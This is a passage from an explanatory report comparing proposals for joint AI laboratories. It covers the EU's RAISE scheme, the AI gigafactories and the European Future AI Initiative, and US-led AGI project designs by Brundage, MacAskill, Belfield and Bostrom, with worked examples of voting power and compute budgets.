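This limits how much is lost with each failure, but the third step is difficult in a body owned by several states. The Centre for Future Generations acknowledged that projects take different lengths of time to show results, which makes it hard to know when to move resources. A government may also resist if the managers cancel a project in its country. The think tank suggested teams of mixed nationality, which would make it harder for any country to regard a project as its own.

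The laboratory would let researchers do less sensitive work fairly openly, but restrict access to its most capable models and to research that could help an attacker. This layered approach to security is closer to Urenco's than to CERN's.

The laboratory would also have tiers of membership, so that a country or company could take part without full rights and access. EU members would form the core, but the think tank also wanted close partners. Its later article named Britain, Canada and Switzerland as countries that could contribute talent, money and infrastructure.

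The think tank favoured setting up the laboratory as a joint undertaking, a partnership that the EU can create under its existing treaties. The EU already uses this form for EuroHPC, which buys and runs supercomputers with member states and companies. The Council of the EU can create a joint undertaking by majority vote, so the laboratory would not have to wait for every national parliament to ratify a new treaty. But it would depend on EU institutions and their budget rules.

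The members' representatives would set the strategy and budget, and a professional director would run the research. The Centre for Future Generations wanted both technical and political people on the governing bodies. It advised against decisions by consensus because they had caused trouble in earlier European ventures. The record is more mixed, since Urenco has lasted more than fifty years under three governments that decide unanimously.

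### RAISE and the gigafactories

The Commission did not adopt this plan. It divided the task between a research scheme and a programme of data centres.

The research scheme is the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which replaced the research council that von der Leyen had promised. It is part of a strategy for AI in science that the Commission published in October 2025, along with a plan to speed up the use of AI in industry. ITPro's *Will the future of AI be made in Europe?* put the funding for the two at more than 1 billion euros. RAISE began in November 2025 as a pilot with 107 million euros. The Commission describes it as a virtual institute. It funds and connects researchers who stay at their own universities and laboratories, and helps them get data and computing time.

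The Centre for Future Generations had told the Commission beforehand that this would address only part of the problem. The Commission was worried that European scientists were adopting AI too slowly. The Centre's *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* attributed the slow adoption to Europe having too little trustworthy AI of its own.

Von der Leyen presented the data centres, called AI gigafactories, in February 2025 as part of InvestAI, a plan to mobilise 200 billion euros of mostly private money. Each should have about 100,000 advanced AI chips, roughly four times as many as the largest public AI centres the EU was setting up at the time. She called the partnership "akin to a CERN for AI" (European Commission, 2025) and said it would let all European scientists and companies develop very large models, "not just the biggest".

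The EU first planned four gigafactories. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest, for sites in 16 member states. More than a year later, the EU opened the formal call for seven gigafactories, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

### How closely these plans follow CERN

CAIRNE, a network that has campaigned for a central campus since 2018, objects that none of the Commission's measures follows the CERN model. Its members would benefit from such a campus, so the network is not neutral, but a comparison with CERN's rules and history supports most of its complaint.

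| CERN | RAISE | Gigafactories |
|---|---|---|
| States founded it and govern it by vote | The Commission runs it as part of EU research funding | Companies and public bodies form a separate partnership for each site |
| One main laboratory | Existing institutions across Europe | Several data centres |
| Its own staff design and run the machines | Researchers stay with their employers | Operators run the computers, and customers do the research |
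| Governments pay | The EU pays | Private investors pay most of the cost |
| It publishes its results | EU grants require open publication | Customers decide what to publish |

The Commission bases its case for a "CERN for AI" on shared equipment. Most institutions cannot afford a large computing cluster, so a shared one would do for them what CERN's accelerators did for physicists. Sharing a cluster also avoids taking scientists away from universities and companies that need them, and it serves more than one research programme.

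This is a reasonable case for shared computers, but a weak one for calling them a "CERN for AI". Physicists went to CERN because it brought the people who designed the machines together with those who planned the experiments, and they agreed on a few large projects. A gigafactory sells or allocates computing time to customers who may have nothing to do with one another. Gigafactories will help if Europe lacks computing power, but not if it lacks a place where several hundred specialists can spend years on one difficult problem. Spreading 107 million euros among existing institutes will not do much to fill that second gap either.

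### The plan for a frontier laboratory

In November 2025, France and Germany held a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin. *Summit on European Digital Sovereignty* (Council of the European Union, 2025), their account of the event, attributed Europe's exposure partly to its dependence on a few international providers. Around this time, the two governments and the Commission were planning to launch a new laboratory, the European Frontier AI Initiative, in early 2026.

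This plan was much closer to what the Centre for Future Generations had asked for. The laboratory would develop models that "push the frontiers of AI" and would be the best-funded non-profit of its kind in the world. It would offer competitive salaries and scientific freedom, and pass promising ventures to private investors once the investors were ready to take over. The Centre welcomed the plan and described a distinct role for the laboratory alongside the Commission's other schemes. Gigafactories could supply the computing power and RAISE could coordinate outside researchers, while the laboratory did the sensitive work in-house.

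The think tank also warned that time was short. It said the cost of developing a frontier model was growing 3.5-fold a year, and cited estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute, that from 2027 only organisations with budgets in the billions would be able to train one. The early 2026 date passed, but the laboratory that followed in December has the same three backers among its founders and a similar structure, so it probably grew out of this plan.

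### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the Commission at a summit in Paris. The French presidency's official text, *Europe Launches EFAI* (Élysée, 2026), describes an open, non-profit laboratory for research that would pay off too slowly for venture capital and that needs more computing power and engineering than universities have.

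EFAI aims to go beyond large language models, the text-producing AI behind today's chatbots. Libnanews lists EFAI's main subjects as models of the physical world, new methods of learning, simulation, and tools to speed up scientific research. A model of the physical world is designed to predict what will happen after an action, such as how a stack of boxes will move if a robot pulls one out. Engineers could use such predictions to compare designs before building anything.

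These subjects suit EFAI's budget. The founders value the first phase at more than 1 billion euros, about a thirtieth of what the Centre for Future Generations wanted for three years. Private partners have promised 800 million of this over five years, or 160 million a year. EFAI therefore could not keep up with the leading companies by training ever larger language models. It could still make an important discovery if a different kind of model needed less computing power, or if companies had neglected a good idea. But a promising method would eventually need a large, expensive test, and EFAI might have to hand the work to a company.

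The private contribution comes from partners that include AMD, an American chip designer, and Schwarz Digits, the computing branch of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl. Super Express, a Polish newspaper, reports that these two companies are providing all of it, worth more than 800 million euros. Part of the contribution will be computing time and help from engineers. Nobody has announced how much each company will give or how much will be cash, which the laboratory needs to pay salaries.

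AMD's role also limits the independence that EFAI is supposed to bring. If researchers develop their methods on AMD's chips, they will rely on an American supplier that has to obey American export rules. Europe has no comparable chip designer, so EFAI could hardly avoid this, but it could reduce the risk by using several suppliers.

The seven governments would contribute up to 100 million hours a year on public computers' graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. The full amount would keep roughly 11,400 chips running day and night for five years. The official text says the governments are "planning" to provide this, but Libnanews and Super Express report that they are still studying it.

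The total is also a poor guide to what researchers could do with it. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, so they need to be close together with very fast connections. If seven countries each offered a little time on a different machine, EFAI could run many small experiments but might not be able to train one large model. The governments have not yet said which machines they would use or how they would divide the hours among themselves.

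### The consortium and its laboratory

The governments plan to pool their computing time through a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC). The EU created this legal form in December 2022 for digital projects involving several countries. One existing EDIC, based in France, supports language technology and European language models.

An EDIC is set up in four steps:

1. At least three member states agree on its statutes, which cover matters such as its tasks, seat, contributions and voting rights, and apply to the Commission.
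2. The Commission examines the application.
3. A committee of representatives from all the member states gives its opinion.
4. If the Commission approves, it adopts a decision that gives the consortium legal personality, so that it can own property, sign contracts and employ staff.

An assembly of members then takes the main decisions, including the budget, and appoints a director. Only states that contribute, in money or in kind, can vote. Other member states can join later on fair terms. The statutes may also allow companies, non-EU countries and international organisations to join, but the member states must keep a majority of the votes, however much the others pay. The Commission attends without a vote, though it can veto decisions about work funded by certain EU programmes.

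This makes an EDIC a special-purpose intergovernmental body, though one that depends on EU law more than CERN does. The states write the statutes, but the consortium does not exist until the Commission approves it, and the EU's Court of Justice settles disputes among the members. In return, the founders avoid CERN's long wait for ratification, although each country must still complete its national procedures before it joins.

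The consortium would be the shareholder of a separate non-profit European company, which would do the research, hire scientists, choose projects and divide the computing time among them. As at Urenco, managers could then make everyday decisions without asking every government. If the consortium remains the only shareholder, AMD and Schwarz Digits will not gain control of the laboratory by owning part of it. They could still have considerable influence, since they have promised most of the announced money, and only for five years.

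For now, a committee of scientists and entrepreneurs is advising on who should lead the laboratory, what it should study first and how it should share out public computing time. Its members include Bernhard Schölkopf, a founder of ELLIS, and Piotr Sankowski, who directs the Polish research institute IDEAS. The members serve in a personal capacity, as CERN's first planners did, but they have less freedom because the governments have already announced EFAI's structure and general direction.

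### What the founders have settled

By early December 2026 the seven governments had announced their intention to create EFAI, but neither the consortium nor the laboratory legally existed.

| Subject | Announced | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Seven states, with others welcome | National approval in each country |
| Private contribution | 800 million euros over five years | Each partner's share, and how much is cash |
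| Public computing | A plan for 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years | A firm commitment, the machines and each state's share |
| Consortium | The Commission will speed up the approval process | The formal decision to create it |
| Laboratory | A non-profit company under the consortium | Its director and first programmes |
| Results | Open science, with start-ups to develop some of them | Licences for results and models |
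| Timetable | Operations to begin in 2027 | Other contributors, due to be named in the second quarter |

Who benefits from EFAI's work will depend on how it licenses the results. If it publishes everything, including its model weights, any university or company can use its work, and American companies with larger computers may profit first. If it keeps some results for European start-ups, it will be less open than CERN, and its members may argue over which country's companies should get them. EFAI has one advantage over Eurochemic, the nuclear fuel company that trained its members to compete with it. EFAI is supposed to produce new companies and does not need to sell anything, so it will not lose income when its researchers leave to start businesses.

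The founders present EFAI as a way to strengthen Europe's industry, science and democracy, and have not proposed to limit what anyone else may build. Unlike MAGIC, the proposed laboratory with a monopoly on advanced AI, EFAI would add another developer. That matters little while it studies simulations and early ideas. But if it ever produced a model with dangerous abilities, its commitment to open science would conflict with the need to protect the weights, and the founders could not take the model back once they had published it.

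## Proposals for an AGI project led by the United States and its allies, 2024 to 2026

The seven governments behind EFAI left the United States out of their laboratory. Since 2024 several writers have argued that the United States should instead lead a group of allies in building AGI. They think a joint project without the leading country in AI would struggle to stay at the frontier or to slow anyone else down. No government appears to have taken up any of their plans.

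### Brundage's CERN for AI

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wanted to merge the leading efforts into a single civilian project. His late 2024 post *My recent lecture at Berkeley* gave two practical reasons. The best security engineer and the best safety engineer each work for one company, which may not be the one with the most capable system. The companies are also so closely matched that none can stop to fix a problem without falling behind, while a project with a long lead could take the time to do so.

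His plan has four steps, which would overlap in practice:

1. Members jointly design secure chips and data centres. Brundage observed that the largest AI data centres were insecure and that the secure ones, which governments run, were small.
2. Companies test one another's models, pool their safety research and agree on the conditions for going further. The public helps to decide how much risk to accept, such as whether a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe is tolerable.
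3. Members pool computers, engineers and trade secrets to build systems far beyond human ability.
4. The project shares the results through scientific discoveries, remote access and weaker versions of its models.

Security comes first because any advance the project made without it would probably be stolen. Members could begin with small commitments. For example, one company might contribute 1 per cent of its computing power, a second might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3 per cent. Members could also sign a contract that binds them only once enough others have signed.

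Brundage wanted the United States to lead from the beginning, with early help from its closest intelligence partners and from countries that supply the chip industry. He hoped that every country would eventually join. He thought the main obstacle to support was the lack of a detailed plan, and he said his own sketch did not settle the project's legal form, its voting rules, how far it would replace existing companies or who could sell the results. He was also unsure whether to exclude military work.

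Brundage also accepted that a badly designed project could concentrate power dangerously, so he proposed keeping the technology in one place while spreading decisions about it among many people. Higher-stakes decisions would need approval from more people. Randomly chosen citizens might make some decisions, since a country with a secret project of its own could use its vote to slow the joint one. Brundage pointed to electricity companies, which are often monopolies but have to follow government rules. They obey because the state is far stronger than they are. A project that had built AGI, or the government that hosted it, might have less to fear from disobeying.

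### Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill, who had co-written the earlier study of Intelsat, worked out many of the details that Brundage left open. He published his plan and a draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He called the plan unfinished, did not expect to continue working on it, and was sure that many of the specifics were wrong. He wanted a plan to exist in case an event suddenly made governments willing to act.

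MacAskill defines AGI strictly, as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. He is mainly concerned with an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and progress becomes extremely fast. He wants one developer to have a monopoly for at least a short time, so that it can pause for a few months at a dangerous point without a rival overtaking it. He also wants to prevent any single country from controlling the result. He thinks most of the value of an international project comes from achieving both.

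#### Founders and shares

The project would begin with advocates in the United States persuading their government to open talks. Meanwhile, a small group of other democracies would agree on a common position, which would strengthen their bargaining power. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of advanced chips.

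Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group so that China can join more easily. Taiwan could buy shares later under the name Chinese Taipei, perhaps at a discount if it provided chip factories. The project would therefore depend heavily on a supplier without any of a founder's powers. MacAskill concedes that the founding group is unjust to most of the world's population, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to give several countries some control over AGI.

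The United States would own 52 per cent of the project, and the other eight founders would together own 15 per cent. Countries and companies that joined later could buy 23 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent would go to countries that followed the project's rules, whether or not they joined. Votes would be allocated according to ownership, but companies would have no votes.

The United States would have enough votes to decide ordinary business alone. It would take two-thirds of the votes to make major decisions, such as which company builds the AGI, when to release a model, and what limits to place on the AI's goals, for example so that it is not loyal to one country or person. MacAskill's summary of the plan also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but his draft treaty does not.

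MacAskill argues that allies have reason to help pay for the project even though the United States would hold a majority of the votes. The likely alternative, in his view, is AGI under American control with no votes for allies, and the United States would not accept a smaller share. That is a good reason for an ally to prefer this project to nothing. But an ally's votes would protect it only while the United States respected the treaty, and a country with sole control of AGI might no longer need to do so.

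#### Control of the computers and the weights

Forethought's plan therefore includes physical protection against an American takeover. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. The project would encrypt the model weights and give each founder part of the key, so at least six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them.

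A mathematical method called secret sharing makes this possible by dividing a key so that any six parts can rebuild it, while five reveal nothing about it. This protects a stored model well. To use the model, however, the founders would have to unlock it on somebody's computers. The shutdown switches would matter most then, because a host government could try to seize the working copy.

In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, another version of the same text, MacAskill admits that the United States might refuse the switches. He suggests that each founder could instead own a fixed fraction of the chips and be able to destroy its own. That would be easier for the United States to accept, but it would protect the allies less, because destroying their own chips would not stop the American ones.

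#### The ban on outside training

Members would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project. The draft treaty limits outside training to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, a thousand times the limit in MAGIC and roughly fifty times the estimate for GPT-4. A developer could exceed this limit if it had the project's permission and accepted oversight to verify that the new model could not do much of the work of AI research. The exception suggests that MacAskill's greatest fear is an outsider starting its own intelligence explosion.

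The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. That should attract the companies and give the project a long lead. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost a trillion dollars by the end of the decade even without the project, and doubts that governments would raise ten trillion for one, so he thinks they would have to start fairly soon.

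He acknowledges that this would bring AGI sooner, but would accept that in return for being able to stop and start development later. The risk is that the members would pay for the larger runs and then fail to agree on a pause, which would speed up the technology without adding any caution.

#### Terms for countries outside

A country could stay out of the project and still benefit if it was "in good standing". It would have to show that it had not tried to train models above the limit without permission, and it could not attack members. In return, it could:

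- buy remote access to models that the project chose to offer
- trade in AI products
- receive part of the profits
- rely on a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty

Half of the 10 per cent of shares set aside for these countries would be split equally among them, and the other half by population. If a hundred countries qualified, each would receive 0.05 per cent of the project from the first half. A country with a fifth of their combined population would receive another 1 per cent from the second. Countries that broke the rules would get nothing and lose all trade related to AI.

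These terms give outsiders a reason to cooperate and are more generous than anything Intelsat offered to non-members. But the members would vote on who was in good standing, and a non-member would have no switch or key to enforce the promise about sovereignty.

### The comparison with other ways to build AGI

MacAskill compares his project with three alternatives and finds something to say for each.

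| Alternative | Advantages of the joint project | Advantages of the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| American government project | Constrains any one country; more legitimate; more likely to share benefits; possibly a longer lead | Less bureaucracy; fewer participants who could leak secrets |
| Regulated companies | Less racing; more time to manage risks; possibly better security | Less concentrated power; more innovation |
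| UN-led project | More feasible; fewer concessions to authoritarian states; no deadlock in the Security Council | More legitimate; more likely to include China |

He tentatively prefers the joint project, but he is least confident that it would be better than regulated companies. A joint project would spread power more widely than an American government monopoly but less widely than several competing companies, since governments would be replacing competitors with a single developer.

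Forethought's *AGI and World Government*, by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, helps to explain the concern by considering which kind of developer could become powerful enough to be, in effect, a world government. It argues that a private company is the least likely, because its own government starts with far more military and police power, whereas a government-run project has no such authority above it.

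The best reply is that competition might not last. If an intelligence explosion put one company far ahead, its government would probably take control, creating a national monopoly. A coalition would be safer than that, because each member would demand checks on the others. MacAskill adds that few leaders of democracies want to be dictators, so a group of them is less likely to abuse power than a single leader who does.

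This reply depends on an explosion that is fast and gives one developer a large lead. MacAskill has become more hesitant on this point. He now gives more weight to the possibility that software improvements alone would produce only a modest acceleration, and that companies would solve the main safety problems because their customers want reliable products. If both are true, there is much less need for a monopoly.

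### An allied project on the model of a fighter aircraft

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield proposed a partnership in which allies would have less formal power. His plan also included national regulation of frontier AI, an international inspection agency, and an agreement to sell advanced chips only to countries that accept the agency's rules. He dated the paper September 2024 and posted it online in July 2025.

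Belfield rejects CERN as a model because rivals can share particle accelerators, which have few military uses. He considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable. He prefers the model of the programme that built the F-35 fighter. The United States led it with Lockheed Martin as the main contractor, and allies including Britain, the Netherlands and Australia shared the cost. Each ally's place in one of three tiers determined how much technology it received, which contracts its firms could bid for and how soon it got its aircraft. Belfield admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

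In the AI partnership, the American government would probably make the decisions after consulting its allies and the companies. Allies would have no votes, but they could negotiate terms before joining, object later and withdraw. The data centres would be in the United States, and its security agencies would guard them. Belfield thought companies needed this help. No AI company then met the third of five security levels devised by RAND, an American research institute. Stopping a determined state requires the fourth or fifth.

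The partnership would grow in five phases:

1. The allies agree on a pilot project and order the next generation of AI chips in advance, since companies will already have bought the current one.
2. The partnership trains a frontier model, with careful testing throughout, and gives members access.
3. If the pilot succeeds, members decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger computer and model.
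4. Chip companies sell their newest chips to the partnership first, or only to the partnership, and remaining frontier developers join it.
5. The partnership negotiates monitoring arrangements with rivals, who stay outside.

Belfield stresses that the fourth phase does not ban private development, since companies could still build smaller models or adapt the partnership's models. But companies that want to train frontier models would be unable to buy the chips, which would have much the same effect as a ban.

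He compares the partnership with private companies and a national project on seven qualities. He ranks the partnership first for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding rivalry and resisting misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. These are his own judgements, and a ranking does not show how large the gaps are, so the last place for feasibility could outweigh the five first places.

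Belfield argues for including allies mainly because they would make secret misuse harder. An American president who wanted to use AI in a surprise attack would have to persuade or deceive partners who knew when each training run began and how much computing power it used. Rivals might then feel less threatened. But allies who know about a model's training may not know how the American government uses it afterwards, especially if it runs on American soil under American guard.

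The allies' right to withdraw also loses value over time. Before the project succeeds, an ally can take away money, researchers or equipment. Afterwards, the United States has the model weights and needs its allies less. Britain had a similar experience after helping to build the atomic bomb, when Congress cut it off from the technology in 1946.

Belfield accepts that the partnership would concentrate power by reducing perhaps four frontier projects to one. He responds that rising costs are already driving out all but the richest companies, and that Congress and the courts would have to supervise the project closely. That oversight would work better for Americans than for people in allied countries, who cannot vote for Congress.

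### What Washington would gain

The United States already has leading AI companies and access to enormous capital, so it is not obvious why it would share an AGI project with its allies. MacAskill and Belfield both cite shared costs, foreign researchers and a secure supply of chips as reasons. Belfield adds that Canada, France and Scandinavia have plenty of affordable electricity. MacAskill suggests that talented Americans might also be more willing to join an international project than a purely governmental one.

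MacAskill also writes that allies could threaten to refuse to supply chips and chipmaking machines, sell them to China instead, forbid their citizens to work on American projects, or close their markets to American AI. Some countries might even threaten cyberattacks or war. He acknowledges that these threats look unlikely today, but argues that countries would behave differently if they expected AGI to leave them powerless. He also thinks the threats need not be very credible, because his plan asks the United States to give up little.

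Belfield is more cautious about a project without the United States, which he treats as the allies' second choice, useful mainly for bargaining. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China, and he doubts that Britain or France could replace it.

Other writers take that second choice more seriously. In a policy brief that Public AI (2025) announced, Joshua Tan, Brandon Jackson, Robin Berjon and Diane Coyle propose a public-private frontier laboratory for Europe and other middle powers. They call it an "Airbus for AI", after the European aircraft maker that ended Boeing's dominance of the market. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) estimates that such countries could probably assemble enough computing power to produce a frontier model within a few years, though they would need much more investment to keep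 up. It also counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the allies' strength, because it includes people who left for American companies and may not want to return.

American politicians' expectations about AI may matter more than any of this. MacAskill thinks that if they expect AI to be about as important as electricity or the internet, they will care mostly about sharing costs. If they expect an intelligence explosion, they will accept much larger sacrifices, and their allies' threats will become more believable. He thinks a joint project is more likely in the second case, but that the first case is more likely to occur. In his view, a government that expected AGI to bring overwhelming power would also have a stronger reason to keep it for itself.

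*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this difficulty for joint laboratories in general. It argues that governments might really build a new laboratory that tries to catch up, but that this would probably do little for safety. More helpful options, such as a pause followed by a merger of all the companies, are probably unrealistic. Brundage, however, thought the project could be useful without including everyone, because even a few companies and countries could make progress together on security and safety. His argument is persuasive for his first two steps, since a small group could develop secure chips. But such a group could not stop a race among the developers who stayed outside.

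### Open Global Investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubts that governments need to create a new organisation. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that companies continue to develop AGI while investors worldwide, including foreign governments, buy shares in them. Each company's home government would regulate it but promise not to seize it. Bostrom says the present situation is already fairly close to this, so his plan is partly an argument against nationalisation.

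The plan works with one AGI company or several, and Bostrom does not choose between them. In his example of a single American company, the government helps it buy its competitors and waives antitrust laws. A foreign country and its citizens could own up to a fixed limit, such as 20 per cent. Anyone could buy ordinary shares, but shares with more votes might be reserved for founders and for citizens of countries that accept rules on responsible AI.

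Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American government project, which would exclude the 95.8 per cent of the world's people who live elsewhere. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. If every American owned an equal part of the project and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be:

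1 − 0.042 = 0.958, or about 0.96

Bostrom estimates the figure for the world's share ownership at between 0.90 and 0.92, slightly less unequal. Both figures are very high. He did not calculate one for a project that several countries own.

A few owners could also control a widely owned company. Bostrom's illustration includes ordinary shares with one vote each and special shares with a thousand. If 1 per cent of the shares were special and the rest ordinary, the owners of the special shares would control 91 per cent of the votes (1,000 of every 1,099). Bostrom says that votes should ideally be spread widely too, but existing owners would have little reason to give them up.

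#### Speed and legal protection

Bostrom's best argument is that governments need years to negotiate a treaty and may have only a few before AGI arrives, whereas the companies already exist and investors can buy shares in some of them. Private money could also replace the huge public contributions that an Intelsat for AGI would require. ITER supports his point about time, since its founders took twenty-one years to get from a summit to a signed agreement. But Intelsat's founders took only two years after Congress passed its satellite law, so a determined leading country can move faster than he implies.

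He also argues that American law protects shareholders better than it protects treaty partners. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in writing during the war that cooperation on atomic energy would continue, but Congress ended it in 1946. A treaty approved by the Senate would be stronger than those agreements between leaders, but Congress could still override it, because American courts follow whichever came later, the treaty or a new law. By contrast, the Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation when it takes private property, and foreign shareholders can sue.

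This protection suits investors who want money, but a country that bought shares to have a say in AGI would be much less satisfied with compensation for losing them. Bostrom acknowledges that American governments have frozen or seized foreign assets during security crises and already limit what foreign investors in defence companies may own, vote on or see. He therefore suggests supplementing property law with treaties, overseas data centres and technical safeguards.

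Under one of those safeguards, a group of countries would regularly send signed electronic messages to the company's data centres, and the computers would keep running only while enough messages arrived. The threshold could be set so that no country could stop the company alone, but two-thirds of them together could. This would spread power more evenly than a switch that any one member could use, though the United States would have to agree to it.

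#### Who would profit

Bostrom recognises two reasons why other countries might prefer an Intelsat for AGI. A government-owned project might seem more legitimate, and the United States would normally tax an American company's profits before they reached foreign shareholders.

When the paper appeared on LessWrong, a reader who had declined to invest in Anthropic raised the further objection that the plan would approve an enormous windfall for the founders and early investors of companies the reader believed had made a catastrophe more likely. One reply was that governments could tax extreme gains more heavily, for example by adding 10 percentage points to the rate on incomes above a trillion dollars. Such a tax would leave the owners with most of the money, and a much higher one would break the promise against confiscation that the plan relies on.

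Regulation is the other weak point in Bostrom's plan. If AI progress became very fast, officials could not write rules quickly enough, so he expects the company and the government would have to work unusually closely, perhaps as partners. The plan would then be much like Belfield's, except that it would involve shareholders instead of allies.

### China outside the project

A project led by the United States and its allies might end the race among their own companies but intensify the one with China. MacAskill lists this as a disadvantage compared with a UN-led project. He would invite China to join, but not as a founder, because he assumes the United States would not accept it as one. China would have to stop its own frontier training and buy a minority share in a project with an American majority. The Soviet Union turned down a similar position in Intelsat, where much less was at stake.

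If China refused, MacAskill would rely on excluding it from AI trade and on the project's long lead. Belfield would keep China behind by restricting its access to chips, and reassure it by sharing edited safety tests and allowing some monitoring. He argues that a project with many partners could provide this evidence more easily than a secret national one, because it would have to produce the evidence for its own members anyway. Brundage thinks the project cannot put off the question of China for long. He hopes a public effort to improve security, with little secrecy about its aims, might eventually persuade both countries to take part.

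The project's lead gives it time to be careful but also makes it more frightening to countries outside it. Belfield notes that a rival that cannot win must accept American dominance, reach an agreement or threaten force. Such a country might attack the data centres or steal the model weights before the gap became too large. MacAskill's offer of profits and access aims to make an agreement more attractive, but a government that fears for its survival may care little about profits.

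Bostrom would let China buy voting shares. He admits that this would not currently persuade a rival to give up its own programme, and expects it only to reduce the urgency a little. It might do more if everyone came to believe that racing was likely to end in disaster. He does not specify which countries would send the messages that keep the data centres running. Including China would give it a much stronger reason to trust the company, but would also give the United States a much stronger reason to reject the arrangement.

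## Votes, money, time and custody in the 2025 and 2026 designs

MacAskill's plan for an American-led AGI project would give the United States 52 per cent of the votes. That is enough to control any decision that needs a simple majority, but the United States could have only about half of the power over decisions that need a larger one.

### How much a vote is worth

The usual measure of voting power is the Banzhaf index, named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who published it in 1965. A member's index is its share of all decisive votes, counted across every coalition the members could form. A vote is decisive if it turns a losing coalition into a winning one.

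Suppose member A has 52 per cent of the votes and members B, C, D and E have 12 per cent each. If decisions need a simple majority, A wins every vote, even when the other four vote together against it. Only A's vote is ever decisive, so its index is 100 per cent and theirs is zero.

If the decision needs two-thirds, A and one partner fall just short with 64 per cent, while A and two partners have 76. The other four cannot win without A, which therefore has a veto. Eleven coalitions can win:

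| Winning coalition | Number of coalitions | Times A is decisive | Times each partner is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and two partners | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| A and three partners | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| A and all four partners | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 11 | 3 |

A partner is decisive only in the smallest winning coalitions, because the larger ones would still win without it. A casts 11 decisive votes and each of the four partners casts 3, making 23 in all. A's index is therefore 11/23, or 48 per cent, and each partner's is 3/23, or 13 per cent. The two-thirds rule brings each member's power close to its share of the votes.

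A small member can also have votes that never affect the result. In Euratom's original Council, France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A decision on a Commission proposal normally needed 12 votes. Because the other five countries each had an even number of votes, their votes in favour could never total 11, so Luxembourg's vote could never change the result.

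The index treats every coalition as equally likely, although allies often vote together and rivals rarely do. Its figure of 48 per cent for A in the example also does not show that A can block any proposal.

In Forethought's version of the AGI project, the eight smaller founders would together hold 15 per cent of the shares. With the United States, they would hold 67 per cent, just over the two-thirds needed for a major decision. If the eight had equal shares and no later member supported a major decision, any one of the eight could block it.

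But that assumes major decisions need two-thirds of all shares. The draft treaty does not specify whether to count unsold shares or company-owned shares, which carry no votes. If both are excluded and companies buy the full 23 per cent on sale, countries would hold the other 77 per cent. The United States' 52 per cent of shares would then give it 67.5 per cent of the votes, enough to make every major decision alone.

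The plan as MacAskill summarises it would prevent this, because it also requires the consent of six of the nine founders. If only the founders voted, a major decision would need the United States and at least five of the other eight. There are 93 such coalitions, and the United States is decisive in all of them, so it keeps its veto. Each ally is decisive when exactly four of the other seven allies have joined, which can happen in 35 ways. The total is 93 + 8 × 35 = 373 decisive votes, so the American index falls to 25 per cent and each ally's is 9 per cent. Allies negotiating from this plan should ensure that the treaty itself includes the requirement.

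A founding agreement must also specify what happens when a vote fails. A veto helps members who want to keep training if training continues until a vote stops it, but helps the more cautious members if training stops at set points until a vote resumes it. The draft treaty requires a two-thirds vote to deploy a model, release its weights or adopt the safety policy for development. It does not list a pause in training as a major decision, so the United States could order or refuse one by itself unless the safety policy already called for it.

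The default would matter even more in a body with two equal owners. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose that the United States and China jointly back one laboratory. If the two had equal votes, each could veto any decision, and every disagreement would lead to the default the agreement set for a deadlock.

### What the money would buy

According to the Élysée, EFAI's founders plan to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 GPUs running continuously (100 million ÷ 8,760 hours). That is nearly half the number in Jupiter, Europe's fastest supercomputer, which has about 24,000.

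The allocation is generous for public research but much less impressive by company standards. OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open European language models, announced that it had received just over 10 million hours across four supercomputers (OpenEuroLLM, 2025). Meta reported using about 31 million hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024. EFAI's allocation would cover about three such runs a year if EFAI used it for nothing else.

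Reddel and Pataki of the Centre for Future Generations estimated in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that a European laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to compete with the leading companies by 2026. Each superchip contains two GPUs, which makes the total about 400,000 GPUs.

The number of arithmetic operations in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the running time in seconds and by the useful operations each chip performs per second. The table assumes a 90-day run with chips working at about 40 per cent of their advertised speed. It also assumes that EFAI uses chips like Nvidia's H100, although EFAI's governments have not yet said which machines they will use.

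| | EFAI's planned hours, spread evenly | The Centre for Future Generations' request |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 11,400 | 400,000 |
| Useful operations per second, each | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Operations in 90 days | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁷ |
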